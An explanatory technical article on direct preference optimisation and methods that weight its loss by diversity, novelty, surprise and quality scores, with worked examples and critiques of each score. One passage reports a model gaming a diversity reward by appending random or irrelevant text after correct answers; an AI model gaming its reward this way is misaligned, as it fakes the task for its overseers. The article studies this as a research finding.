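# Steering language models by adding score signals to direct preference optimisation

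## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on prompts that each come with two responses and a label recording which one a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that became widely known through ChatGPT.

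The label is a single bit that records which response won. It doesn't measure how original the winner was, how far it differed from other possible answers, or how good it was. Some later methods score responses for such properties and use the scores in DPO's loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss and the few steps that lead to it show where a score can enter.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and pairs

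A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever text already stands there. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 therefore has probability 0.01. Responses of ordinary length have tiny probabilities, so the mathematics uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6. A log-probability of −40, which is common for a sentence or two, is a probability of roughly four in a billion billion.

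A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each response token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt tokens because the model does not need to predict user questions.

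A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response (the winner, $y_w$) and a rejected one (the loser, $y_l$). It therefore gives the model an example to avoid as well as one to imitate, while SFT supplies only examples to imitate. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations, each ending with two model-written replies and a label for the one a person preferred. Lambert observes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now get their labels from a strong language model that rates other models' outputs. Labels can also come from task outcomes. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, builds 1,150 pairs by following two alternative actions to the end of the task and comparing the results.

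### From preferences to a loss

The derivation starts from an assumption about how judges choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

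When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance for the higher-reward response is 73% if the rewards differ by 1 and 95% if they differ by 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these chances, and the derivation uses this later.

RLHF applies this assumption in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judges' choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, while charging it for moving away from a frozen copy of itself from before preference training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

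$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the model being trained. It equals zero only when the two models agree exactly. The constant β sets how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

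This objective has an exact solution. Some algebra turns it into the task of minimising the divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two coincide:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting sharper and lets the model move further from the reference. For example, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.2, the better one becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, but only 1.5 times as likely at β = 0.5.

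$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute, and for this reason the formula was of little practical use by itself. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to run it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

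The troublesome term, the one with $Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for winner and loser, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains for each response is the implicit reward,

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. Making the observed choices as probable as possible then means minimising the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

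$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or text generation during training. Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under both the trained model and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the derivation also requires the trained model to be flexible enough to represent the ideal one.

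### What a training step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)}_{\text{between 0 and 1}} \, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, and the factor in front sets the size of the update. This factor approaches 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by giving the loser a much higher implicit reward, and approaches 0 when the winner's is much higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method that omitted this factor but still raised winners and lowered losers could make the model's output degenerate.

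Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 experiments, and the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −35. The loser might be more probable simply because it is the more ordinary sentence.

| State of the trained model | Winner log-prob. | Loser log-prob. | Implicit rewards (winner, loser) | Gap | Loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −35 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
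| Small move the right way | −39 | −36 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| Larger move the right way | −38 | −41 | 0.2, −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Move the wrong way | −44 | −31 | −0.4, 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.171 | 0.69 |
| Both responses less likely | −43 | −46 | −0.3, −1.1 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the loser is still about 20 times as likely as the winner, but the implicit rewards already rank the pair correctly because they measure how much each response's likelihood has changed from the reference model. In DPO, "ranked wrongly" always means that the implicit rewards are in the wrong order.

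The loss in the last row is identical to that in the third, although the winner has fallen to a twentieth of its original probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace this to the form of the loss. Shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and once the gap is wide, almost no gradient remains to raise the winner again. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows winner and loser both losing probability in real training runs of a 410-million-parameter model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers that report the same tendency. DPO therefore pushes the winner up and the loser down, but the only result it reliably produces is a wider gap between them.

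Researchers do not agree on the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several candidates, including pairs whose two responses are very similar, limited model capacity, and a "squeezing effect". *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes the squeezing effect as probability moving from the responses in the pair to outputs the model already favoured. This could hinder attempts to steer a model towards originality, because an unusual preferred response could lose probability to stock phrases even as the loss improves. Lambert says the exact impact is not well known.

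### Where DPO stands now

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge chose DPO's output over a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, with each at its best setting. Later comparisons have mostly favoured reinforcement learning. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, concludes that reinforcement learning methods perform slightly better, perhaps because DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set of responses written by other models or earlier versions of the same model. Much of the recent growth in training has been in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and in merging specialist models.

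DPO nevertheless remains widely used because it takes little compute and is easy to run. *Davinci-Tool* follows the 2023 recipe exactly: supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the result as reference model, then the standard loss. Lambert judges that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, a caution that applies to every modification of the loss, including those that use scores.

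### What the loss leaves out

At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has the same loss, 0.693, and the same gradient factor, one half, however good the winning response is. After that, a pair's factor depends only on how far training has shifted the model's preference between its two responses.

Viano and colleagues point out that a preference label is the same whether both responses are good, both are poor, or one is good and the other poor. Widening the gap between the responses makes sense in the last case. But the model should learn to imitate both responses if both are good, and unlearn both if both are poor.

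Preference pairs also don't record how much better the winner is. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts pairs in which the winner is marginally better with pairs in which the loser contains harmful or misleading content, and notes that most methods treat the two kinds equally. The Bradley-Terry model can capture the difference when many judges label the same pair. In that model a larger difference in reward means a higher chance of winning, so a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split would pull the language model towards different reward gaps. When each pair has only one label, as is common, the loss treats both kinds of win as certain. It keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so it pushes the model to widen the gap without limit, even for a narrow win.

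Some practitioners filter out weak preference pairs before training. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reword the way people explain events in their lives, has a language model score several candidate rewordings and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. It discards any pair whose scores differ by less than 0.5. The DPO loss does not use the scores, however, so a pair that barely passed the filter counts as much as one with a far larger margin.

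The DPO loss also doesn't account for how rare a response is. The implicit reward divides the response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, so only the change counts. If training raises the log-probability of a common winner from −20 to −18, and that of a very unusual one from −60 to −58, each earns an implicit reward of 0.2 at β = 0.1. The parameter updates will differ because the two texts have different gradients, but the loss attaches no extra value to the unusual one. The loss also has no term for the other responses the model might have given to the same prompt, so a winner that resembles all of them counts as much as one that resembles none. For a developer worried that preference training narrows a model's output, this is the most important omission.

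The proposed remedy is to score each response for the property of interest, such as novelty or average distance from the other responses to the same prompt, and use the score to alter the pair's loss. Diversified DPO (DDPO) and creative preference optimisation (CrPO) both multiply the loss by a score, so that some pairs influence training more than others.

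## Scoring a response for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality

DDPO uses one score per winner, while CrPO uses up to four. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) took novelty, surprise and quality from the psychology of creativity, where theorists generally require a creative product to be new, surprising and valuable. They added diversity because creative answers tend to vary widely from person to person. Software computes all four scores without human ratings.

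CrPO scores only the winning response in each training pair. That response already has a higher human creativity rating than the other, so a nonsensical response seldom receives a large weight. Ismayilzada and colleagues use the same formulas to test a trained model's output for diversity, novelty and surprise, but that output has not been filtered by human ratings. A flaw in a formula can therefore distort both the training and the measurement of its success.

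### Deviation: the diversity score

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. The numbers define an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. Ismayilzada and colleagues use the embedding model jina-embeddings-v3.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

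$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number. The deviation of a winner $y_w$ is its average cosine distance $d$ from the other responses in a comparison set $Y_x$ for the same prompt:

$$\delta(y_w) = \frac{1}{|Y_x| - 1} \sum_{y_i \in Y_x,\; y_i \neq y_w} d(y_w, y_i)$$

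Suppose a prompt asks for unusual uses of a brick, and three responses have embeddings that lie in a plane at 0°, 20° and 90°. The cosine distance is 0.06 between the first and second, 1 between the first and third, and 0.66 between the second and third. The last column of the table adds a fourth response, unrelated to bricks, whose embedding is perpendicular to the other three.

| Response | Direction | Deviation among three | Deviation among four |
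|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a door open | 0° | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Stop a gate from swinging | 20° | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Grind it into red pigment | 90° | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| "The last train leaves at six" | perpendicular to all | – | 1.00 |

The formula ranks the three real answers sensibly, with pigment first and the two door-stops behind it. But the off-topic sentence scores higher than all of them, because the formula doesn't use the prompt. Including that sentence also raises every other response's deviation.

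Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for diversity among its responses, measured with embeddings. The model learned to raise its diversity score by giving the correct answer first and then adding random or irrelevant text. The researchers then switched to a reward model that graded the whole response.

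Deviation also depends on which other responses are in the data. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), who introduced DDPO in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, point out that if a prompt has only two responses, both always have the same deviation, since each can differ only from the other. Deviation therefore can't distinguish between the responses in a dataset with one pair per prompt. Chung and colleagues compare a response with all others for its prompt, whereas the CrPO formula compares it only with other preferred responses. A preferred response that resembles every rejected response but no other preferred one would have a low deviation under Chung and colleagues' rule and a high one under CrPO's. Under either rule, a common idea counts as unusual if no other response in the sample contains it.

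The embedding model determines which differences count. Chung and colleagues distinguish semantic diversity from style diversity but use the same deviation formula for both. Their example prompt asks for a story about a dog on the moon, which one writer might turn into an adventure and another into an account of lonely moon life. A semantic embedding should place these stories far apart. If both writers chose the lonely dog but one wrote a diary and the other a mock scientific report, a semantic embedding could place the stories close together, while a style embedding, meant to capture manner rather than content, should separate them. A developer who uses only semantic embeddings should not expect the score to favour unusual voices.

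### Novelty: a gap in word spread

The novelty score uses distances between words inside a single text. Psychologists call the average of these distances divergent semantic integration (DSI), and Johnson and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a way of extracting creativity from narratives. A text that brings together remote ideas should have a larger DSI than one whose words all belong to the same subject. For a text with $n$ distinct words $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the average is

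$$\mathrm{DSI}(y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(t_i, t_j)$$

CrPO then takes the absolute gap between a winner's DSI and that of the preferred responses to the same prompt:

$$\nu(y_w) = \big|\,\mathrm{DSI}(y_w) - \mathrm{DSI}(Y_x)\,\big|$$

The word distances in the three-word answer "brick, wall, house" are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.4. The distances average 0.6 in "brick, pigment, portrait" and 0.8 in "brick, orchestra, tide". If the reference value is 0.6, the three answers score 0.2, 0 and 0.2. "Brick, wall, house", the narrowest and most predictable answer, therefore ties with the strangest, and both score higher than "brick, pigment, portrait".

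The absolute value causes the tie. Johnson and colleagues' measure treats wider spread as the sign of creativity, but the absolute value removes that direction, so training on this score can encourage a model equally to write more narrowly or more widely than usual. There is a case for the absolute value if novelty means any difference from the norm, since a plain answer stands out when every other answer to the prompt is extravagant.

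A more basic limitation is that the novelty score compares one summary number per text, not the ideas themselves. An unprecedented idea with an average word spread gets a novelty of zero, and an exact copy of another response gets the same novelty as the original. If the software embeds each word separately, shuffling the words doesn't change the score. Deviation is arguably closer to the everyday meaning of novelty, and it would reveal the exact copy because the distance between the two texts is zero.

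The DSI formula printed in the CrPO paper also differs from the one above. It divides the sum by the number of distinct words, $n$, instead of the number of word pairs, $n(n-1)$. The surrounding text describes DSI as an average of pairwise distances, but the printed formula gives that average multiplied by $n - 1$, so longer texts get larger values. Ismayilzada and colleagues published the paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 with the formula unchanged.

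The next table shows the results of implementing the printed version literally. All the texts have the same average word distance, 0.6, so their novelty should be zero. The definition doesn't specify whether the reference value comes from a typical response or from the pooled words of all the responses, so the table gives both, assuming 20 distinct words in a typical response and 120 in the pool.

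| Distinct words in the text | DSI, averaged over pairs | DSI as printed | Printed novelty, against a typical response | Printed novelty, against the pooled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 29.4 | 18.0 | 42.0 |

Novelty would mostly measure how far a text's length is from normal if the text were compared with a typical response. Comparing it with the pooled words instead would make the shortest text the most novel.

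The reported results suggest that the CrPO code does not follow the printed formula. The tested models have average novelty scores between roughly 0.05 and 0.1. Under the printed formula, one extra distinct word would move DSI by about one average word distance, which is several times larger than these scores. The error is therefore probably in the notation. Anyone who reimplements CrPO from the paper should average over pairs.

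### Surprise: perplexity under another model

The surprise score brings in rarity, which the DPO loss ignores. It asks how improbable the winner is according to a separate language model $S$, for which Ismayilzada and colleagues use the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-27B. The usual measure is perplexity. For a response of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = 2^{-\frac{1}{n} \log_2 P_S(y \mid x)}$$

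A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

The CrPO paper describes its surprise score as perplexity but prints a formula without the $1/n$:

$$\xi(y_w) = 2^{-\log P_S(y_w \mid x)}$$

With a base-2 logarithm this is simply 1 divided by the probability of the whole response. Probabilities of tokens multiply, so the result grows exponentially with length, as some invented token probabilities show:

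| Response | Token probabilities | As printed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 64 | 2.8 |
| Twice as long, equally ordinary | the same four, twice | 4,096 | 2.8 |
| One unexpected word | 0.5, 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 | 1,600 | 6.3 |
| Random words | 0.001 four times | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

Under the formula as printed, the longer ordinary phrase gets a higher surprise score than the short one with the unexpected word. A 40-token text in which each token has a probability of one quarter scores over a trillion trillion. Rescaling these scores to a range from 0 to 1 would leave almost every winning response near zero, with one or two very long or very odd texts at the top.

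The reported numbers again suggest the standard definition. The models' average surprise in the paper's tests lies between roughly 50 and 250, far too low for whole-response values. Training seems to have used the same definition. In CNCL-Penn-State's *MuCE Pref*, the released preference data with the scores attached, the first ten distinct winners have rescaled surprise scores of 0, 0.18 and 0.21, followed by seven between 0.45 and 0.57. Exponentially growing values would probably not be spread so evenly.

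Averaging over tokens fixes most of the length problem, but it also dilutes the effect of a single surprising token. In the table, replacing a token of probability 0.25 with one of probability 0.01 more than doubles the perplexity of a four-token phrase. In a 40-token response, the same substitution raises perplexity by about 8%. A short text can therefore reach high perplexity with one unusual word, while a long story needs unusual wording throughout.

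Perplexity measures unexpected wording, which only partly overlaps with unexpected ideas. Its best-known weakness is that gibberish, like the random words at the bottom of the table, scores extremely high because no model could predict it. The CrPO training responses come from people taking creativity tests, so some presumably contain misspellings, rare names and broken grammar, which also raise perplexity. A surprising idea can have low perplexity if the writer expresses it in ordinary words. For example, a murder story in which the detective turns out to be the victim may contain no improbable sentence. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive scientists define surprise in many ways.

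The surprise score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Gemma supplies them, but the models being trained, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, may assign different probabilities to the same response. A phrase that Llama produces constantly could still count as surprising if Gemma seldom uses it.

### Quality: a reward model's output

For quality, CrPO uses the number that a reward model assigns to the winner:

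$$\gamma(y_w) = R(x, y_w)$$

The reward model is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B-v0.2, which was among the best performers on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank responses correctly. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe its score as a proxy for quality, since quality is hard to define in general and depends heavily on the kind of task.

A reward model reproduces the preferences in its training data, including those that have little to do with an idea's merit. Suppose it gives a reward of 9 to a smooth 150-word paragraph about building a garden wall, and 6 to a blunt ten-word answer about grinding the brick into pigment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 predicts that 95% of judges would prefer the paragraph. That may be accurate for the judges whose choices trained the reward model, if they liked length and polish, but the more conventional answer would still get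 the higher quality score.

Ismayilzada and colleagues guard against length bias when they test their models by adding word and sentence limits to the prompts, based on the median length of human answers to each task, and by telling human judges to ignore length and detail. These precautions do not change the quality scores of the winning responses used in training. People wrote the training responses, so they avoid the long-windedness typical of chat models, but they still vary in length and polish.

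Quality is especially hard to score in creative writing because people disagree so much about what makes it good. This is partly why Chung and colleagues decided against building their method on PPO, which needs a reward model. Their early attempts with PPO also did not work on their dataset. For DDPO, they instead used Reddit readers' upvotes to measure quality.

Another difficulty is that training a Bradley-Terry reward model depends only on reward differences within a prompt, so it doesn't fix a common zero point across prompts. If poems happen to receive rewards from 2 to 5 and suggested uses for a brick receive rewards from 10 to 13, a mediocre use for a brick has a higher quality score than an excellent poem. Rescaling all the rewards together would preserve that order. A developer could avoid this by comparing each winner's reward only with those of other responses to the same prompt.

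### Clusters and the determinant

Chen and colleagues criticise average pairwise distance, which deviation is based on. A set of responses can have a large average distance even if it contains only a few distinct ideas, as long as those ideas are far apart. The paper explicitly includes DDPO in this criticism.

Two sets of four responses can have the same average pairwise distance even when one contains four ideas and the other only two. In one two-idea set, two responses are identical answers about doors and two are identical answers about pigment, and the door embeddings are perpendicular to the pigment embeddings. Four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and the other two at distance 0, so the average is 0.67. If four different answers have embeddings that all have a cosine similarity of one third with each other, every pair is at distance 0.67, so the average is the same.

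The tie is no coincidence. For $k$ embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length 1, the average pairwise cosine distance equals

$$1 - \frac{\big\|\sum_i u_i\big\|^2 - k}{k(k-1)}$$

It therefore depends only on the length of the embeddings' vector sum. Any two sets of the same size with equally long sums get the same score, however differently their members are arranged.

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) replace the average with a determinant. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), samples $k$ responses to a prompt and builds a matrix $L$ of their pairwise similarities, where $L_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j$. The diversity of the set is $\det(L)$. For two responses, this is $1 - \cos^2(u_1, u_2)$, which is 0 if the texts are identical and 1 if their arrows are perpendicular. In general, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows $u_i$ span. If two arrows coincide, the box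 is flat and the determinant is 0.

This flatness made training unstable because DQO uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls towards minus infinity as the volume approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and use $\log \det(L + I)$, which always lies between 0 and $k$. The table compares the measures for five sets of four responses.

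| Set of four responses | Average distance | $\det(L)$ | $\det(L + I)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two identical pairs, perpendicular | 0.67 | 0 | 9 |
| All different, every cosine one third | 0.67 | 0.59 | 13.9 |
| All perpendicular | 1.00 | 1 | 16 |
| Two identical pairs, opposite | 1.33 | 0 | 5 |

The last row is the strongest argument against the average, which scores two ideas pointing in opposite directions above four mutually perpendicular ones. But the determinant also behaves oddly here, because it gives the opposite pairs the same value as four identical responses. Three arrows in a plane, 120° apart, also have $\det(L) = 0$, even though three arrows can't be farther apart. Chen and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it pushes a model to use more of the embedding space, but a reader might not agree that three such answers lack diversity. Exact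 cases like these should be rare in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, and the identity matrix reduces their effect.

Chen and colleagues tried both measures on a toy task in which a model recommends a city to visit. They sampled each trained model 100 times:

- After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times.
- After training with average pairwise distance, it recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, with Budapest and Barcelona sharing the other 15.
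- After training with the determinant, it recommended 11 cities, led by Budapest with 45, Chiang Mai with 22 and New Orleans with 19.

With pairwise distance, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations, which fits the prediction about clusters. The determinant did better, but by less than its total of 11 cities would imply, because seven of them came up only once and the top two still made up 67% of the recommendations.

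The determinant produced moderate gains on broader tasks. For general instructions, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences across ten responses was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for PPO, and the average reward was slightly higher. Replacing the embedding model with either of two alternatives changed little, but the weight of the identity matrix mattered much more. Cutting that weight to a tenth raised the proportion of distinct sequences from 0.69 to 0.96 and lowered the average reward from 6.56 to 3.44. Like deviation, a strict volume measure evidently rewards a model for leaving the topic.

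The clustering objection applies fully to methods like DQO, in which the model writes the responses and can drift towards two far-apart stock answers. DDPO and CrPO score a fixed collection of responses, so the model cannot change the set to raise its scores, but clusters can still distort the weights. For example, if eight winners share one idea and two share another, perpendicular to the first, each of the eight has a deviation of 0.22 and each of the two has 0.89. Each of the two then gets four times the weight of each of the eight, even though the two duplicate each other. This could teach the model little more than a second stock answer.

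The determinant could in principle supply weights for DPO as well. DQO credits each response by dividing $\det(L + I)$ for the whole set by the same determinant with that response left out. This ratio is 1.5 for every response in the set of two perpendicular pairs and 1.88 in the set of four different answers, although deviation is 0.67 in both.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually validate an automatic score by correlating it with human ratings of the same texts. A correlation of 1 means that the score matches the ratings perfectly apart from scale, and 0 means that the score does not help predict the ratings.

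The CrPO training data allow a small check of this kind, because each winner has a human rating from 10 to 50 as well as the four scores. The opening rows of the CNCL-Penn-State release contain ten distinct winners for a single task, which asks for an original solution to a problem faced by a student who works in a pizzeria. The raters judged originality. The averages, after rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, are:

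| Human rating | Winners | Diversity | Novelty | Surprise | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 34 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Neither of the two answers with the top human rating has the highest value on any score, and the seven lowest-rated winners average higher than those two on all four. Across the ten winners, the correlations with the human rating are −0.27 for diversity, −0.27 for novelty, −0.06 for surprise and −0.46 for quality. With so few texts, none of these differs reliably from zero. All ten answers had already won a comparison, which narrows the range of ratings and tends to weaken any correlation. The figures therefore can't establish that the scores fail in general, but they do show that, at least on one problem, the answers given large weights can easily differ from the ones people rate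 highly.

A single originality rating is also an imperfect test of four different scores, because nobody rated these answers separately for surprise or quality. Deviation measures how much a response differs from the others in its set, and a response can differ without being more creative. Proper validation would need ratings for each property across many tasks, including ratings of the losing responses.

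Chen and colleagues compared a different kind of automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human judges. Both judged which of two models gave more diverse responses on 18 prompts, with four responses from each model per prompt. They report that the human and GPT-4o-mini verdicts were highly correlated and agreed on most of the prompts. This supports using a language model to judge diversity, though the sample was small. It supports the determinant only indirectly, in that people generally found the responses of the model trained with it more diverse.

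Language models may be better at scoring individual answers too. Tests of divergent thinking ask people to list many possible answers to an open question. In a 2023 paper that Ismayilzada and colleagues cite, Organisciak and colleagues found that language models score these tests far better than semantic distance does. CrPO's diversity and novelty scores are both based on semantic distance.

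## Normalising and combining the scores

CrPO's four scores have different units and ranges. In the tests that Ismayilzada and colleagues ran, the models' averages fell within roughly 0.05 to 0.09 for novelty, 0.20 to 0.45 for diversity, 50 to 250 for surprise and −10 to 30 for quality. The quality figures come from a reward model trained for the tests, so the range of the training scores may differ, and individual responses vary more than averages do. The figures still show why a developer can't simply add the raw scores. Take two invented winners:

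| Winner | Novelty | Diversity | Surprise | Quality | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60 | 20 | 80.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 240 | −5 | 235.3 |

B gets almost three times as much weight as A, although it scores higher only on surprise. Leaving novelty and diversity out of the sum would change either total by less than 1%.

Raw quality is also a problem because a reward model can output negative numbers. If quality were the only score, B's pair would have a weight of −5. Minimising −5 times the DPO loss maximises the loss, so training would push the model towards the loser.

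### Min-max scaling, z-scores and ranks

Min-max scaling sends the lowest score in a set to 0, the highest to 1 and the rest to proportionate positions in between:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean. Ranking keeps only the order of the scores. The table shows all three methods applied to five perplexities, one of them an outlier, along with min-max scaling of their logarithms.

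| Perplexity | Min-max | z-score | Rank, from 0 to 1 | Min-max of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.01 | −0.51 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.04 | −0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 860 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

Min-max scaling squeezes the four ordinary responses into the bottom 4% of the range. Without the outlier, their scores would have run from 0 to 1. Z-scores don't help, because they too only shift and stretch the scores, leaving the gaps in the same proportions. They also make four of the five scores negative, so a developer would have to shift the scores again before using them as weights.

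Ranks discard the size of an outlier, so the step from 20 to 30 counts the same as the step from 50 to 860. This is useful if the top response is gibberish and harmful if it is the one truly unexpected answer. Taking logarithms first is a compromise that keeps some of the outlier's lead.

The Reddit votes that Chung and colleagues used to train a reward model for their tests included a severe outlier. The median story had 2 votes and the most popular had 23,079. Plain min-max scaling would give a story with 6 votes, at the 75th percentile, a score of 0.0002. Training on the raw votes was unstable, so the researchers took logarithms repeatedly and then scaled the result to between −1 and 1. Their published code takes the logarithm 100 times by default, which puts a story with 2 votes about a third of the way up the scale. Perplexity has no upper limit either, but the CrPO paper mentions no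 such step for surprise.

### From deviations to weights in DDPO

DDPO handles each prompt separately. For a prompt with $n$ responses, the procedure is:

1. Compute every response's deviation, including the losers'.
2. Apply min-max scaling to the $n$ deviations. If they are all equal, the formula would divide by zero, so every response gets 0.5 instead.
3. Multiply each scaled deviation by $n$ and divide by the sum of all $n$ scaled deviations.

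The last step makes the weights sum to $n$:

$$w_i = \frac{n \, \tilde{\delta}_i}{\sum_{j} \tilde{\delta}_j}$$

Chung and colleagues added it because they wanted a prompt's total weight to correspond to its number of responses. Otherwise, a prompt could gain influence merely because its scaled deviations happened to be high. With three responses, the calculation goes as follows:

| Deviation | After min-max scaling | Final weight |
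|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 |

The raw deviation of the third response is twice that of the second, but its weight is four times as large. The first response gets no weight, even though its deviation is 0.2. Min-max scaling discards the absolute size of the deviations, so 0.40, 0.41 and 0.44 would also become 0, 0.6 and 2.4. Small differences that may only be noise in the embeddings can therefore produce weights as unequal as large differences do.

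A single odd response can also get a very large weight when a prompt has many responses. The prompt with the most responses in the training data had 500. If one of those responses had a scaled deviation of 1, one had 0 and the other 498 had 0.1, the first would get a weight of 9.8 and each of the 498 would get 0.98.

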